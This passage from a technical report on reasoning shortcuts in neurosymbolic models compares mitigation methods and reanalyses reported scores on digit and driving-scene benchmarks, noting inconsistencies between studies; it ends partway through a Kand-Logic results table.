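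LTN differs from the other two mainly in its response to H. A result from a debate about probabilistic frameworks may help explain why. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) shows that a model which predicts its concepts independently cannot minimise the Semantic Loss while remaining undecided between several valid solutions. If the rule forbids red and green lights at the same time, for example, the model can minimise the loss only by being certain that a particular one is off, even without evidence for that choice. On digit sums, this would push DPL and SL towards a definite reading before H or C has much influence. LTN uses a different loss and might commit less firmly to one reading.

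Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute this diagnosis and attribute the bias towards deterministic solutions to an improper application of neuro-symbolic methods. The combination experiment cannot settle the question, because all three frameworks predicted the digits independently and they differed in loss, weights and the route from concepts to labels all at once. A direct test would use the same weights for H and C in all three frameworks and record the concept scores throughout training, to show whether DPL enters the merged mapping early and whether LTN ever does.

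## Variation between random seeds and between repeated studies

A neural network's initial weights and the order of its training examples depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds can therefore learn different concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained ten models per setting in their combination experiment on MNIST-EvenOdd and published the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A later study repeated the experiment, so the scores can be compared between seeds and between studies.

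### The 2025 repetition

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) repeated the 2023 experiment to compare the older mitigations with its own method, which classifies images by their similarity to annotated examples. The repeat covered all seven combinations of R, H and C in each of DPL, SL and LTN, with ten seeds each, for a total of 210 models. The table compares the mean concept F1 scores and standard deviations from the two studies. The 2025 scores are rounded to whole points.

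| Mitigation | DPL 2023 | DPL 2025 | SL 2023 | SL 2025 | LTN 2023 | LTN 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 4 ± 5 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 4 ± 4 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 5 ± 4 |
| R | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 7 ± 0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 1 ± 0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5 ± 2 |
| H | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1 ± 0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 1 ± 0 | 53.9 ± 0.7 | 55 ± 14 |
| C | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1 ± 0 | 21.5 ± 6.2 | 22 ± 1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 12 ± 0 |
| R and H | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 9 ± 2 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 1 ± 0 | 38.1 ± 16.7 | 61 ± 10 |
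| R and C | 1.9 ± 4.4 | 1 ± 0 | 61.5 ± 7.8 | 46 ± 7 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 10 ± 0 |
| H and C | 88.0 ± 6.3 | 96 ± 6 | 41.5 ± 8.2 | 31 ± 7 | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 98 ± 0 |
| R, H and C | 96.2 ± 0.2 | 98 ± 0 | 47.2 ± 9.8 | 35 ± 10 | 98.5 ± 0.2 | 95 ± 0 |

In both studies, H and C together, with or without R, produce good concepts in DPL and LTN but not in SL. Across the 21 settings with a mitigation, the two studies' means correlate at about 0.98 and differ by 6 points on average (author's calculation). SL's four best settings are also in the same order, with R and C at the top.

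This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent studies would provide, because Andolfi and Giunchiglia ran the mitigation code published by Marconato and colleagues and annotated the same two digits, 4 and 9. An error in that code would affect both columns of the table. The repetition therefore tests whether the results hold with new seeds, on other hardware and perhaps with other settings, but not whether they hold in a new implementation.

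### Changes too large for chance alone

Some of the middle scores moved a good deal. To judge whether seeds could explain this, one can compare each change with its standard error. For two means over ten runs each, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{10}}.$$

The score for R and C in SL fell by 15.5 points, nearly five times the standard error of 3.3 points. The scores for the other two SL combinations of C with another mitigation fell by about three standard errors each. The score for R and H in LTN rose by 23 points, or 3.7 standard errors (author's calculations). Seeds alone would rarely produce differences this large, so the two studies probably also differed in their settings.

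LTN with C may be an example of such a difference. Marconato and colleagues gave C a weight of only 0.01 in LTN, and concept F1 stayed at 0.2. In the repetition, concept F1 was 12 and 26% of the digits were correct. The annotated digits 4 and 9 fill 8 of the 32 places in the 16 training pairs, so a model that learned only those two would get 25% of the digits right (author's calculation). C seems to have had a much stronger effect in the repetition than a weight of 0.01 would allow. The 2025 appendix lists a learning rate and a batch size for each framework, and entropy weights for DPL and LTN, but no weight for C.

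A result can also pass a significance test in one study and fail to reappear in another. In the 2023 results, adding R to H lowered LTN's score by three standard errors. In the repetition, the same addition raised the score from 55 to 61, or about one standard error. The 2023 figures suggest that R interferes with H in LTN, but that conclusion would have been wrong for the repetition.

The drop in SL when H was added to R and C is more stable, at 14 points in 2023 and 11 in 2025. Both drops were close to three standard errors or more (author's calculations), so differences between seeds are not enough to explain them.

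### What a standard deviation shows about the runs

A mean of 50 could come from ten runs that each read about half the digits correctly, or from five complete successes and five complete failures. The standard deviation often distinguishes these cases. For scores between 0 and 100 with mean $m$, it can be at most

$$\sqrt{m(100 - m)},$$

and it reaches this maximum only if every run scores either 0 or 100. (Some software divides by nine instead of ten when computing a standard deviation over ten runs, which raises the value by about 5%. The conclusions below hold either way.)

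The ten runs of H in LTN scored 53.9 ± 0.7, so all of them must have scored close to 54, each learning some digits and not others. A split between runs that learned the intended mapping and runs that fully exchanged even and odd digits would have given a standard deviation near 50. The collapse scores from the repetition are also evidence against such a split. The repetition has a similar mean but a standard deviation of 14, twenty times as large, though still far too small for a split. The low standard deviation in 2023 may mean that the runs shared some source of randomness, as the multi-task results from the same paper also suggested.

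The 2023 score for LTN with R and H, 38.1 ± 16.7, cannot be a mix of complete successes and complete failures either, since its standard deviation would then be near 49. The published confusion matrix comes from the run with the best label score, which classified the odd digits correctly and learned a shortcut for the even ones. Such a run has a concept F1 of about 50 if it never reads an even digit as an odd one. Seven runs at 49 and three at 13 would give almost exactly the published numbers (author's calculation). Other combinations would also fit, but most of these runs probably learned only some of the digits.

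For R and C in DPL, the standard deviation of 4.4 is larger than the mean of 1.9. This happens when most scores are near zero and one or two are higher. Nine runs at 0.5 and one at 15 would fit, as would eight at 0, one at 14 and one at 5 (author's calculation). Even the best of these runs would have misread most digits, so there is no sign that trying more seeds would produce an occasional success. The repetition, with 1 ± 0, has no such outlier.

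For H and C in DPL, the mean of 88 is below the threshold of about 95 that Marconato and colleagues use for success. With a standard deviation of 6.3, at most four of the ten runs can have reached 95, because five would require a standard deviation of at least 7 (author's calculation).

The published confusion matrix for this setting shows a run that classified almost every digit correctly but failed on 7. If it mistook every 7 for one of the more common digits and classified the others perfectly, its concept F1 would be 88.0, the same as the mean over all runs (author's calculation). Marconato and colleagues report that other runs recovered all ten digits. Those runs score well above the mean, so some of the remaining runs must score below it.

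The remark is hard to reconcile with the matrix, which should come from the run with the highest label F1. A run that misreads 7 but reads 3 correctly gets the wrong sum for 3 + 7, which makes up an eighth of the pairs. A run that recovers every digit should therefore have a higher label F1. Perhaps the runs that recovered every digit used other settings, or the matrix comes from a different run.

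The 2025 paper also includes DPL models that train on altered copies of one annotated image per digit before each pass through the main data. Their concept F1 is 81 ± 33. Eight runs at 97 and two at 17 would produce these figures (author's calculation). Most of these runs probably succeeded and a few failed badly, whereas the 2023 runs with H and C, which had a similar mean, were all fairly good but mostly incomplete. Someone who can check the concepts of several models might prefer the method that uses altered copies, because it would probably yield an excellent model sooner.

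The 2025 figures contain an inconsistency that limits how far such reasoning can be applied to them. If concept collapse is the percentage of the ten digits that go unused, its value for a single run is always a multiple of 10. LTN with H and C has a mean collapse of 1, which requires one run at 10 and nine at 0. That gives a standard deviation of about 3, but the published value is 0. For LTN with H, a mean of 8 requires a standard deviation of at least 4, but the published value is 2 (author's calculations).

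Either the code measured collapse over something finer than single digits, perhaps digit pairs, or the figures after the ± sign are not standard deviations over ten seeds. The first would make any estimate of how many digits a model uses less reliable, including the earlier estimates based on the same collapse scores. The second would make the differences between the two studies harder to judge.

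### Three sets of scores without mitigation

The published baselines for MNIST-EvenOdd differ, most of all on labels, even though models without a mitigation should be the easiest to compare because they have fewer settings to choose. The middle column repeats the rsbench scores from Bortolotti and colleagues.

| Baseline score | Marconato and colleagues, 2023 | rsbench, 2024 | *Right for the Right Reasons*, 2025 |
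|---|---|---|---|
| DPL, label F1 | 85.1 ± 4.6 | 94 ± 4 | 94 ± 4 |
| DPL, concept F1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 6 ± 8 | 4 ± 5 |
| DPL, collapse | not reported | 61 ± 8 | 67 ± 5 |
| LTN, label F1 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 66 ± 10 | 66 ± 10 |
| LTN, concept F1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 5 ± 6 | 5 ± 4 |
| LTN, collapse | not reported | 70 ± 1 | 79 ± 8 |

LTN's label F1 is 32 points lower in rsbench than in the 2023 paper, while DPL's is 9 points higher. A general difference in training quality can't easily explain changes in opposite directions.

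At least part of the 2025 column is not a third measurement. Andolfi and Giunchiglia state that they took their baseline scores from rsbench, and the label scores match to the last digit. The concept and collapse scores do not match, and the 2025 paper reports an SL baseline, although rsbench's baseline comparison has no SL models. The row without mitigation therefore seems to combine scores from more than one source.

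This affects any before-and-after comparison. R lowers LTN's label F1 from 98 to 76 when measured against the 2023 baseline, but appears to raise it from 66 to 71 in the 2025 paper. The scores with R differ by only 5 points, so R looks harmful in one paper and mildly helpful in the other mainly because of the choice of baseline.

Several differences could explain the gap in LTN:

- **Data.** All the sources describe the same task, and the 2023 and 2025 papers give the same numbers of examples. The list of training pairs in the 2025 paper includes 7 + 9 with the label 10, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 1 + 9. The same paper describes the test pairs as out-of-distribution. SL's label F1 of 99 rules this out for the published scores, since its label network only ever saw the sums 6, 10 and 12 (author's inference).
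- **Scoring.** A macro-averaged F1 can exaggerate small errors here. Only three sums occur, and common software adds a fourth class with a score of zero if a model predicts any other sum even once, so the label F1 can then be at most 75. But the 2025 paper also gives LTN's label accuracy, and it is only 61%, so the models really do miss many sums.
- **Network.** Unlike the shared single-digit network of 2023, the one listed in rsbench reads both digits together. This gives the model more ways to fit the labels, so it doesn't obviously explain a lower label score, though a joint network may be harder to train.
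- **Entropy term.** At the weight of 10 listed in rsbench for LTN, the entropy term would outweigh the rules, whose loss cannot exceed 1. With the correct sign, it would push the model to use nearly all ten digits. With the wrong sign, it would push the model towards a single digit and a label F1 of about 22 (author's calculation). LTN's collapse of 70 and label F1 of 66 fit neither case.
- **Fuzzy logic.** Marconato and colleagues describe an LTN based on product logic, in which "A and B" has the degree $ab$. Andolfi and Giunchiglia, who used the rsbench implementation, list the minimum of $a$ and $b$ instead.

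The change of fuzzy logic seems the most promising of these explanations. If the model gives two readings the degrees 0.6 and 0.3, a training step raises both under the product but only the 0.3 under the minimum, because the 0.6 doesn't affect the result. Learning under the minimum could then be slower or stall more often, which would fit both the low label score and its large standard deviation. Neither paper tests this, and tuning may also have contributed. Marconato and colleagues searched five learning rates and chose by label F1 on the validation set, while the 2025 paper lists a single rate and ten passes through the data.

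One could find the cause by starting from the rsbench version of LTN and replacing the network, the fuzzy "and" and the training schedule one at a time. Until the cause is known, neither 66 nor 98 should count as a typical label F1 for LTN on this task.

### Which findings hold up

The baselines disagree far more on labels than on concepts. Without a mitigation, mean concept F1 is at most 6 in every framework and every source. Single mitigations also fail in both studies, with none scoring above 55. H and C together score between 88 and 99 in DPL and LTN, but the best SL setting reaches only 62 in one study and 46 in the other.

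The value of adding R to H and C is less certain. In DPL, it raised concept F1 by 8 points in 2023 but by only 2 in 2025. In LTN, it made no difference in 2023 and lowered the score by 3 points in 2025. Since R also requires a decoder, these results give little reason to add it once H and C are in place, except perhaps to reduce the risk of incomplete runs in DPL.

All of this evidence comes from one task, one set of annotated digits and largely the same code, so it supports claims about which combinations work on MNIST-EvenOdd, but not about how often they would work elsewhere.

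Publishing the score of every run would remove most of the guesswork about means and standard deviations. For 24 settings with ten runs each, that is only 240 numbers. Confusion matrices for all runs would show whether different seeds lead to the same shortcut. Researchers should also rerun the baseline in the same code as the mitigations and publish the weight of every loss term.

The share of runs without a shortcut would be the most useful single figure for someone who plans to train one model and rely on its concepts. Marconato and colleagues reported such shares for XOR and full digit addition, but not for MNIST-EvenOdd. Ten runs are too few to estimate the share precisely. Even if all ten succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 successes in a row (author's calculations), which is feasible for small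 digit models but would take a lot of compute for larger ones.

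## Results on driving scenes

Two rsbench tasks, BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA, use driving scenes. Each scene contains many objects, and some of the concept annotations are wrong, whereas each image in the digit tasks shows one digit whose true value is known.

### BDD-OIA: dashcam images and traffic rules

BDD-OIA contains frames from dashcam videos, with 16,082 for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing. Each frame has annotations for four actions and for 21 yes-or-no concepts, which are the possible reasons for those actions. Rules connect the concepts to the actions.

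| Action | Reasons for it | Reasons against it |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | Green light, traffic to follow, clear road | Any reason to stop |
| Stop | Red light, traffic sign, car, person, rider, other obstacle | None |
| Turn left | Left-turn lane, green light for turning left, car ahead turning left | No lane, an obstacle or a solid line on the left |
| Turn right | The same three reasons for the right side | The same three reasons for the right side |

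Further rules connect the concepts with each other. For example, a red light excludes a green one, and the road is clear only if there is no obstacle on it. All six reasons to stop lead to the same action, so a model cannot infer from the action labels which reason applies.

An object detector and a pretrained layer first convert each frame into 2,048 numbers, which the models use instead of raw pixels. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, a single network then predicted all 21 concepts from those numbers. Any predicted concept could therefore depend on anything in the scene, so this extractor was not disentangled, although the paper describes it as disentangled.

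The annotations also have problems, which *Right for the Right Reasons* documents. They often mark a concept as present only if it caused the action. In one frame, pedestrians cross in front of the car but are not annotated, because the car is stopping for a red light. A model that recognises every visible pedestrian would lose points here. In another frame, the annotation includes a rider who has already moved away, which makes sense only with the preceding frames. Some frames are labelled both "move forward" and "stop", a combination that has zero probability in DPL.

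The concepts also differ greatly in frequency. Green lights appear in 34% of the training frames, but pedestrians appear as obstacles in only 0.7%. Concept F1 is the mean over all 21 concepts, so complete failure on pedestrians lowers the score by at most 4.8 points (author's calculation).

### Entropy regularisation and concept supervision in DPL

Marconato and colleagues used only DPL on this task, because it is the only one of their three frameworks that guarantees that the predicted actions obey the rules. They tested H, C and the two together, but not R. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs.

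| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPL | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| DPL with H | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| DPL with C | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| DPL with C and H | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.1 |
| Concept-only training | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.1 |

The last two rows show comparison models. In concept-only training, the team fitted the extractor to the concept annotations alone, then froze it and used DPL only to derive the actions. CBM-AUC, a model by Sawada and Nakamura, learns the annotated concepts together with additional unannotated ones, and a linear layer predicts the actions from both.

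C raised concept F1 by 21 points and lowered label F1 by about 3. H alone raised concept F1 by about 9 points without lowering label F1, but the confusion matrices show that the model still merged many concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts regardless of the true one.

The interaction of H and C in DPL was about +88 points on MNIST-EvenOdd. On BDD-OIA it is 61.7 − 60.5 − 48.1 + 39.4 = −7.5 points (author's calculation), so their benefits partly overlap. The amount of annotation may explain the difference. C covered only two of the ten digits in MNIST-EvenOdd, while BDD-OIA's training frames have annotations for all 21 concepts, which leaves little for H to add.

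The model trained only on concepts scored 60.3 on them, and DPL with C scored 60.5. The action labels and traffic rules therefore added almost nothing to concept quality once the annotations were available. The score probably stays near 60 because of noise in the annotations, rare concepts or the limits of the extractor, rather than reasoning shortcuts.

CBM-AUC did better than DPL with C on both scores, although it does not use the rules. But nothing prevents it from predicting "stop" and "move forward" together, so these results don't make it the better choice for a car. It can also predict actions from its additional concepts instead of the annotated ones, so its label score is weak evidence of whether the annotated concepts have the right meaning.

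### Why "turn left" stayed collapsed

With C, the predicted concepts moved much closer to the true ones for three of the four actions, but the model still merged concepts for "turn left". Marconato and colleagues attribute this to poor annotations, which mark the concepts needed to justify a left turn as absent in many frames where the car could make one.

On such a frame, the label loss and the concept loss conflict. The rules require at least one of the three reasons for "turn left", so the label loss pushes the model to predict one, while the concept loss pushes it to predict none. All versions of DPL ended up predicting these concepts as absent. More annotation of the same kind would only push the model further toward this wrong prediction.

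The concept counts in the 2023 paper fit this explanation. The whole data set has 154 frames with a left-turn lane, 885 with a green light for turning left and 365 with a car ahead turning left. Even if none of these frames overlapped, they would make up only 6% of the total (author's calculation). The corresponding counts for right turns are 6,081, 4,022 and 2,161.

However, *Right for the Right Reasons* lists the counts for these six concepts with left and right reversed. In its training set, 4,303 frames have a left-turn lane and 115 have a right-turn lane. Swapping left and right in one table makes the two tables agree closely, after adjusting for the different numbers of frames, so one of them must have the names wrong.

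If the mistake is only in a printed table, the results are unaffected. But if the code also connected the left-turn rule to annotations for the right, it would produce what was reported, frames that permit a left turn but seem to offer no reason for one (author's inference). Someone should check the code before treating "turn left" as evidence about the quality of human annotation.

### Training with 126 annotated images

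Annotating 21 concepts in 16,082 frames requires about 338,000 separate judgements (author's calculation). To test how well a much smaller set would work, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 frames, less than 1% of the training set, making sure that each concept was present in at least six of them.

They trained one model on these frames before training it on the action labels, and gave another the frames as concept supervision during training on those labels. Their own similarity-based method used the frames as prototypes. All the models in the table are versions of DPL with a separate extractor for each concept.

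| Use of the 126 frames | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Label F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 ± 7 | 8 ± 13 | 61 ± 4 | 82 ± 13 |
| Pretraining | 82 ± 3 | 5 ± 13 | 52 ± 7 | 85 ± 4 |
| Concept supervision | 81 ± 1 | 11 ± 17 | 53 ± 5 | 51 ± 15 |
| Prototypes | 60 ± 3 | 16 ± 15 | 41 ± 8 | 35 ± 11 |

Prototypes achieved the highest concept F1 and the lowest collapse, but these scores are less encouraging than the ranking suggests. A model that reported every concept in every frame would have a concept F1 of about 20. A model that always answered "absent" would have an accuracy of 88, higher than any model in the table, and would get only 2 or 3 of the 21 concepts wrong per frame, compared with about 8 for the prototype model. (The F1 of 20 and the accuracy of 88 are the author's calculations from the training frequencies, assuming that F1 scores only how well a model detects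 that a concept is present.)

Pretraining raised accuracy by 20 points but lowered F1, probably because it taught the model to answer "absent" more often. That answer is usually correct, but it misses anything that is present. The prototype model seems to answer "present" too often, since its low accuracy implies many false positives.

Prototypes also lowered label F1 from 61 to 41, and the two other uses of the annotated frames lowered it by 8 or 9 points. The paper's main results list only concept scores for this task, so these reductions appear only in the appendix.

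The standard deviations also make the gain in concept F1 uncertain. If they were computed over ten seeds, the difference between 8 and 16 is only about 1.3 standard errors (author's calculation). But they may instead show the spread across the 21 concepts. With pretraining, the standard deviation is only 3 points for accuracy but 13 for F1, around a mean of 5. Such a large spread would be more plausible across concepts, with most near zero and a few much higher. In that case, the table doesn't show how much concept F1 varies between runs.

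Another experiment varied the number of frames without concept annotations. As that number grew, the concept F1 of standard DPL fell and its collapse rose, even though its annotated frames stayed the same. The prototype model remained stable. A small set of annotations can lose its effect as more unannotated data is added, which is a concern for driving, where unannotated video is plentiful.

### Why DPL scored 39.4 in one study and 8 in the other

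Without a mitigation, DPL had a concept F1 of 39.4 in the 2023 paper and 8 in the 2025 paper. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from the data, the extractor, the training or the F1 calculation.

The data are an unlikely cause. Both studies used about 16,000 training frames and the same method for turning them into 2,048 numbers.

The extractor was one shared network in 2023 and 21 separate networks in the 2025 runs above. But the appendix of *Right for the Right Reasons* also includes a DPL model without separate branches for different concepts, and it scored 8 too. If this model resembles the shared network of 2023, as its description suggests, the difference in extractors cannot explain the gap.

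Differences in training may have contributed, since the two studies again used different methods to choose learning rates. Label F1 was about 10 points lower in the 2025 study, which would be consistent with weaker training.

The most promising explanation is a difference in how F1 is calculated. For a yes-or-no concept, F1 can be calculated for "present" alone or as the mean of separate scores for "present" and "absent". The two methods give very different results for rare concepts, because "absent" is easy to get right. The 2025 scores cannot be means over both values, since a model with 82% accuracy would then have a concept F1 of at least 41, not 5. The 2023 paper reports an average over the 21 concepts but does not specify how it calculates F1 for each one.

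If the 2023 scores do cover both values, the unmitigated DPL model of 2025, with an accuracy of 62 and an F1 of 8 for "present", would score between 31 and 42 on the same scale (author's calculation). The published 39.4 is within this range, so the difference in metrics alone could explain the whole gap. This remains an inference until someone checks the code, and the two scores should not be compared directly.

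How good the 2023 results look also depends on which values F1 covers. If it covers both "present" and "absent", a model that always answers "absent" scores about 47 (author's calculation). DPL with H, at 48.1, would then be hardly better than a model that ignores the image, and the 60.5 for C would be about 13 points higher than such a model's score. If F1 covers only "present", a model that ignores the image scores at most about 20, which makes all the 2023 scores much more impressive.

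### SDD-OIA and the ambulance rules

Researchers cannot use BDD-OIA to test what happens when the rules change, so Bortolotti and colleagues created SDD-OIA. It has the same actions, concepts and default rules, but its images are 3D traffic scenes rendered in the graphics program Blender. The generator selects actions, then selects concepts that justify them, and then renders a scene with those concepts, so the annotations match the scene.

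The changed task is the ambulance example from the start of the report, with a new variable that selects the applicable rule:

$$(\neg\,\text{emergency} \Rightarrow \text{original rule}) \;\wedge\; (\text{emergency} \Rightarrow \text{alternative rule}).$$

(The paper prints "not emergency" in both halves, which must be a misprint, because no rule would then apply in an emergency.) The team made the same kind of change for stopping, turning left and turning right.

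The driving experiments trained the same five kinds of model as the digit and shape experiments, but did not compare any mitigations. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Model | Label F1, original rules | Concept F1 | Collapse | Label F1, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 80 ± 1 | 49 ± 3 | 86 ± 4 | 62 ± 9 |
| LTN | 82 ± 4 | 46 ± 4 | 81 ± 2 | 72 ± 6 |
| CBM (some concept labels) | 60 ± 12 | 61 ± 4 | 68 ± 6 | 45 ± 5 |
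| NN | 93 ± 18 | 44 ± 2 | 43 ± 28 | 47 ± 19 |
| CLIP | 90 ± 9 | 43 ± 4 | 23 ± 2 | 81 ± 6 |

Label F1 fell by 18 points for DPL and by 10 for LTN. Both drops are more than four standard errors (author's calculation), so chance is not a plausible explanation. DPL's runs scored almost equally well under the original rules, but their scores varied much more under the new ones, with a standard deviation of 9. Someone choosing between these models by their original label scores could not easily have predicted how differently they would perform in an ambulance.

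Concept F1 did not predict which framework would perform better under the ambulance rules. DPL had a slightly higher concept F1 than LTN, but its performance dropped more. This can happen because concept F1 gives equal weight to all 21 concepts, while the ambulance rules depend mainly on a few distinctions, above all between red lights and other reasons to stop.

The other three models' results are harder to interpret because these models have no explicit rules to replace. CBM had the best concepts and the worst label score under the ambulance rules, and CLIP had the reverse. Unless the team retrained the models' final layers, the label scores mainly show how often the old decisions remain correct in the new situation, not whether the concepts can be reused.

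Even for DPL and LTN, shortcuts may not explain the entire drop, because ordinary recognition errors can also matter more under one set of rules than under another. A useful control would be a DPL model trained on all the concept annotations and tested under both sets of rules. Any drop in its performance would show how much of the original drop comes from recognition errors.

None of the three studies tested a mitigation under changed rules. Marconato and colleagues tested theirs on BDD-OIA with the original rules only, as did Andolfi and Giunchiglia. Bortolotti and colleagues changed the rules but compared no mitigations. Their closest case is CBM, which was given about 700 annotated examples covering nine safety-critical concepts and still lost 15 points. However, CBM has no explicit rules, so its result doesn't indicate what the same annotations would do for DPL.

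The missing experiment would train DPL and LTN on SDD-OIA with C, H and both, then replace the rules without retraining the extractor. It should separately score red lights, pedestrians and the other reasons to stop, because the average over 21 concepts could improve without the model learning to tell these reasons apart. SDD-OIA already provides the test images and concept annotations, so most of the work would be training the models.

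## Newer methods tested on the same benchmarks

R, H and C each add a term to the loss. Prototypical models instead change how the extractor turns an image into a concept, so that a few labelled images have more influence. Other recent methods leave the shortcuts in place and try to make the model's confidence reflect which concepts are ambiguous.

### How a prototypical model works

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia replace the last layer of the concept extractor with a comparison to labelled examples. On the digit tasks, the procedure has five steps:

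1. Someone labels a few images of each digit. With one image per digit, that makes ten labels.
2. A neural network $f_\theta$ turns every image into an embedding, here a vector of 64 numbers.
3. The prototype of a digit $c$ is the average embedding of its labelled images $S_c$:

$$\mathbf{p}_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{x \in S_c} f_\theta(x).$$

4. For any other image, the probability of each digit depends on the distance to its prototype:

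$$p_\theta(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert f_\theta(x) - \mathbf{p}_c \rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(-\lVert f_\theta(x) - \mathbf{p}_{c'} \rVert^2\right)}.$$

5. DPL, SL or LTN takes these probabilities as its concept predictions, and its usual loss trains the network on all the labelled sums.

For example, if an image lies at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4, 3 from the prototype for 9 and far from all the others, the model assigns a probability of 0.88 to 4 and 0.12 to 9 (author's calculation). If a digit has more labelled images than its prototype requires, an additional loss term trains the model to classify the extra images correctly. On Kand-Logic, one network handles shapes and another handles colours.

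If only one 4 is labelled, its embedding is the prototype for 4, so the model cannot prefer to read that image as another digit. To learn a shortcut, the network would have to embed the labelled 4 far from the other 4s. This is possible, but networks tend to give similar images similar embeddings (author's inference).

Andolfi and Giunchiglia offer a different explanation, based on the gradient. Writing $z$ for the embedding, $y_c$ for the probability of concept $c$ and $\mathcal{L}$ for the rule loss, they show that

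$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = 2 \sum_c \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_c}\, y_c \Big( \mathbf{p}_c - \sum_{c'} y_{c'} \mathbf{p}_{c'} \Big).$$

Each update therefore depends on how close the image is to each prototype, which the paper says is not the case in a standard network. But multiplying out the squared distance shows that step 4 is equivalent to an ordinary linear layer with weights $2\mathbf{p}_c$ and biases $-\lVert \mathbf{p}_c \rVert^2$. The gradient of an ordinary layer has the same form, with its weights in place of the prototypes (author's calculation). Unlike prototypes, which remain tied to labelled images, ordinary weights can take whatever values a shortcut requires.

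The paper also proves that one labelled image per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as C does with every image labelled. The proof assumes that the network groups all images of each concept around a single prototype, different from those of other concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, this assumption rules out most of the shortcuts, since one labelled digit is enough to rule out the rest if all ten digits stay distinct. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks behave this way.

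### Results with one labelled image per digit

A fair test of prototypes has to give the other methods the same labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia did this in several ways. They also gave the competing models 223 rotated, shifted, rescaled, distorted or noisy copies of each labelled image, which made the comparison harder for their own method. The table shows concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd. Every row except the first uses the same ten labels.

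| Use of the ten labelled images | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 ± 5 | 4 ± 4 | 5 ± 4 |
| Concept supervision during training | 15 ± 7 | 45 ± 27 | 37 ± 35 |
| Pretraining | 55 ± 28 | 42 ± 28 | 39 ± 25 |
| Pretraining, then concept supervision | 81 ± 26 | 71 ± 29 | 64 ± 34 |
| Pretraining again before each pass through the data | 81 ± 33 | 94 ± 12 | 19 ± 26 |
| Prototypes, without altered copies | 96 ± 4 | 98 ± 1 | 95 ± 3 |

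Prototypes have the highest mean in each framework. Their lead over the best alternative is 2.9 standard errors in LTN, but only 1.8 in DPL and about 1 in SL (author's calculation). The difference in reliability is more impressive. If the ± figures are standard deviations over ten seeds, no prototype run can have scored below about 80, whereas some runs of the alternatives must have scored poorly. Reliability would matter more than the mean to someone who plans to train a single model.

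The networks also differed, so some of the gain in the last row may come from that difference. The prototypical models read one digit at a time with four convolutional blocks. The standard models used the rsbench network, which rsbench lists for DPL and LTN as reading both digits together.

Results in other frameworks suggest that pretraining sometimes works better than it does in DPL, SL and LTN. Abductive learning (ABL) searches for digits that are consistent with the label and then trains the extractor on them. After pretraining on the same ten images and their copies, ABL reached a concept F1 of 89, and concept supervision raised it to 93. But in Coherent by Construction Networks (CCN+), a framework whose outputs always satisfy the rules, pretraining reached only 22, compared with 95 for prototypes.

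Andolfi and Giunchiglia discount the ABL result because its label F1 was only 15 to 17, but its label accuracy was 83% after pretraining and 90% with concept supervision added. The low F1 probably comes from the macro-averaging effect described earlier. Stray predictions of 14 other sums would lower a label F1 of 95 to about 17 (author's calculation). The same effect would explain why prototypes appear to lower SL's label F1 from 99 to 74 even though 97% of its labels are correct.

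### Are prototypes better than the older mitigations?

The paper concludes that the older mitigations match prototypes in DPL and LTN only when all three are used together. But two were enough in its own repetition of the combination experiment, where H and C without R scored 96 in DPL and 98 in LTN, compared with 96 and 95 for prototypes. Prototypes clearly win only in SL, where they scored 98 and the best older combination scored 46.

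The older mitigations and prototypes received very different supervision. C used labels for about 3,360 digit images, all of them 4s or 9s, while prototypes used ten labelled images, one of each digit.

I think which digits have labels matters more here than how many labels there are. A model with labels for only 4 and 9 has to work out the other eight digits from the sums, and MNIST-EvenOdd is designed to make that difficult. A model with one labelled example of every digit has to generalise from those examples instead. The success of prototypes shows that they do this well with help from the sums, but not that they make the rules better at identifying digits that have no labels.

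The closest match is concept supervision (C) with the same ten images, which scored only 15 to 45. This supports prototypes over C when labels are few. However, C was also weak in the 2023 experiment until H was added, and the paper does not report C and H together with the ten labelled images. Without that comparison, which would take little work, we don't know whether prototypes are better than the strongest older combination with the same number of labels.

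Practitioners may choose a method by how much labelling it needs, since labelling ten digits takes a minute and labelling thousands takes far longer. The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues still describes effective mitigation without much annotation as an open problem. Prototypes come close to solving it for digits, but they scored only 16 on BDD-OIA.

### Kand-Logic and the contribution of the architecture

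On Kand-Logic, "one labelled image per concept" means nine labelled objects, one for each combination of shape and colour, so each shape and each colour appears three times. An object detector trained on augmented versions of these examples first cuts the objects out of the images.

This comparison is better controlled than the one on digits because the standard models also had separate networks for shape and colour. The table lists concept F1 followed by label F1.

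| Method | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, separate networks | 25 / 33 | 20 / 33 | 22 / 34 |
| Pretraining, one network for shape and colour | 58 / 44 | 57 / 43 | 56 / 43 |
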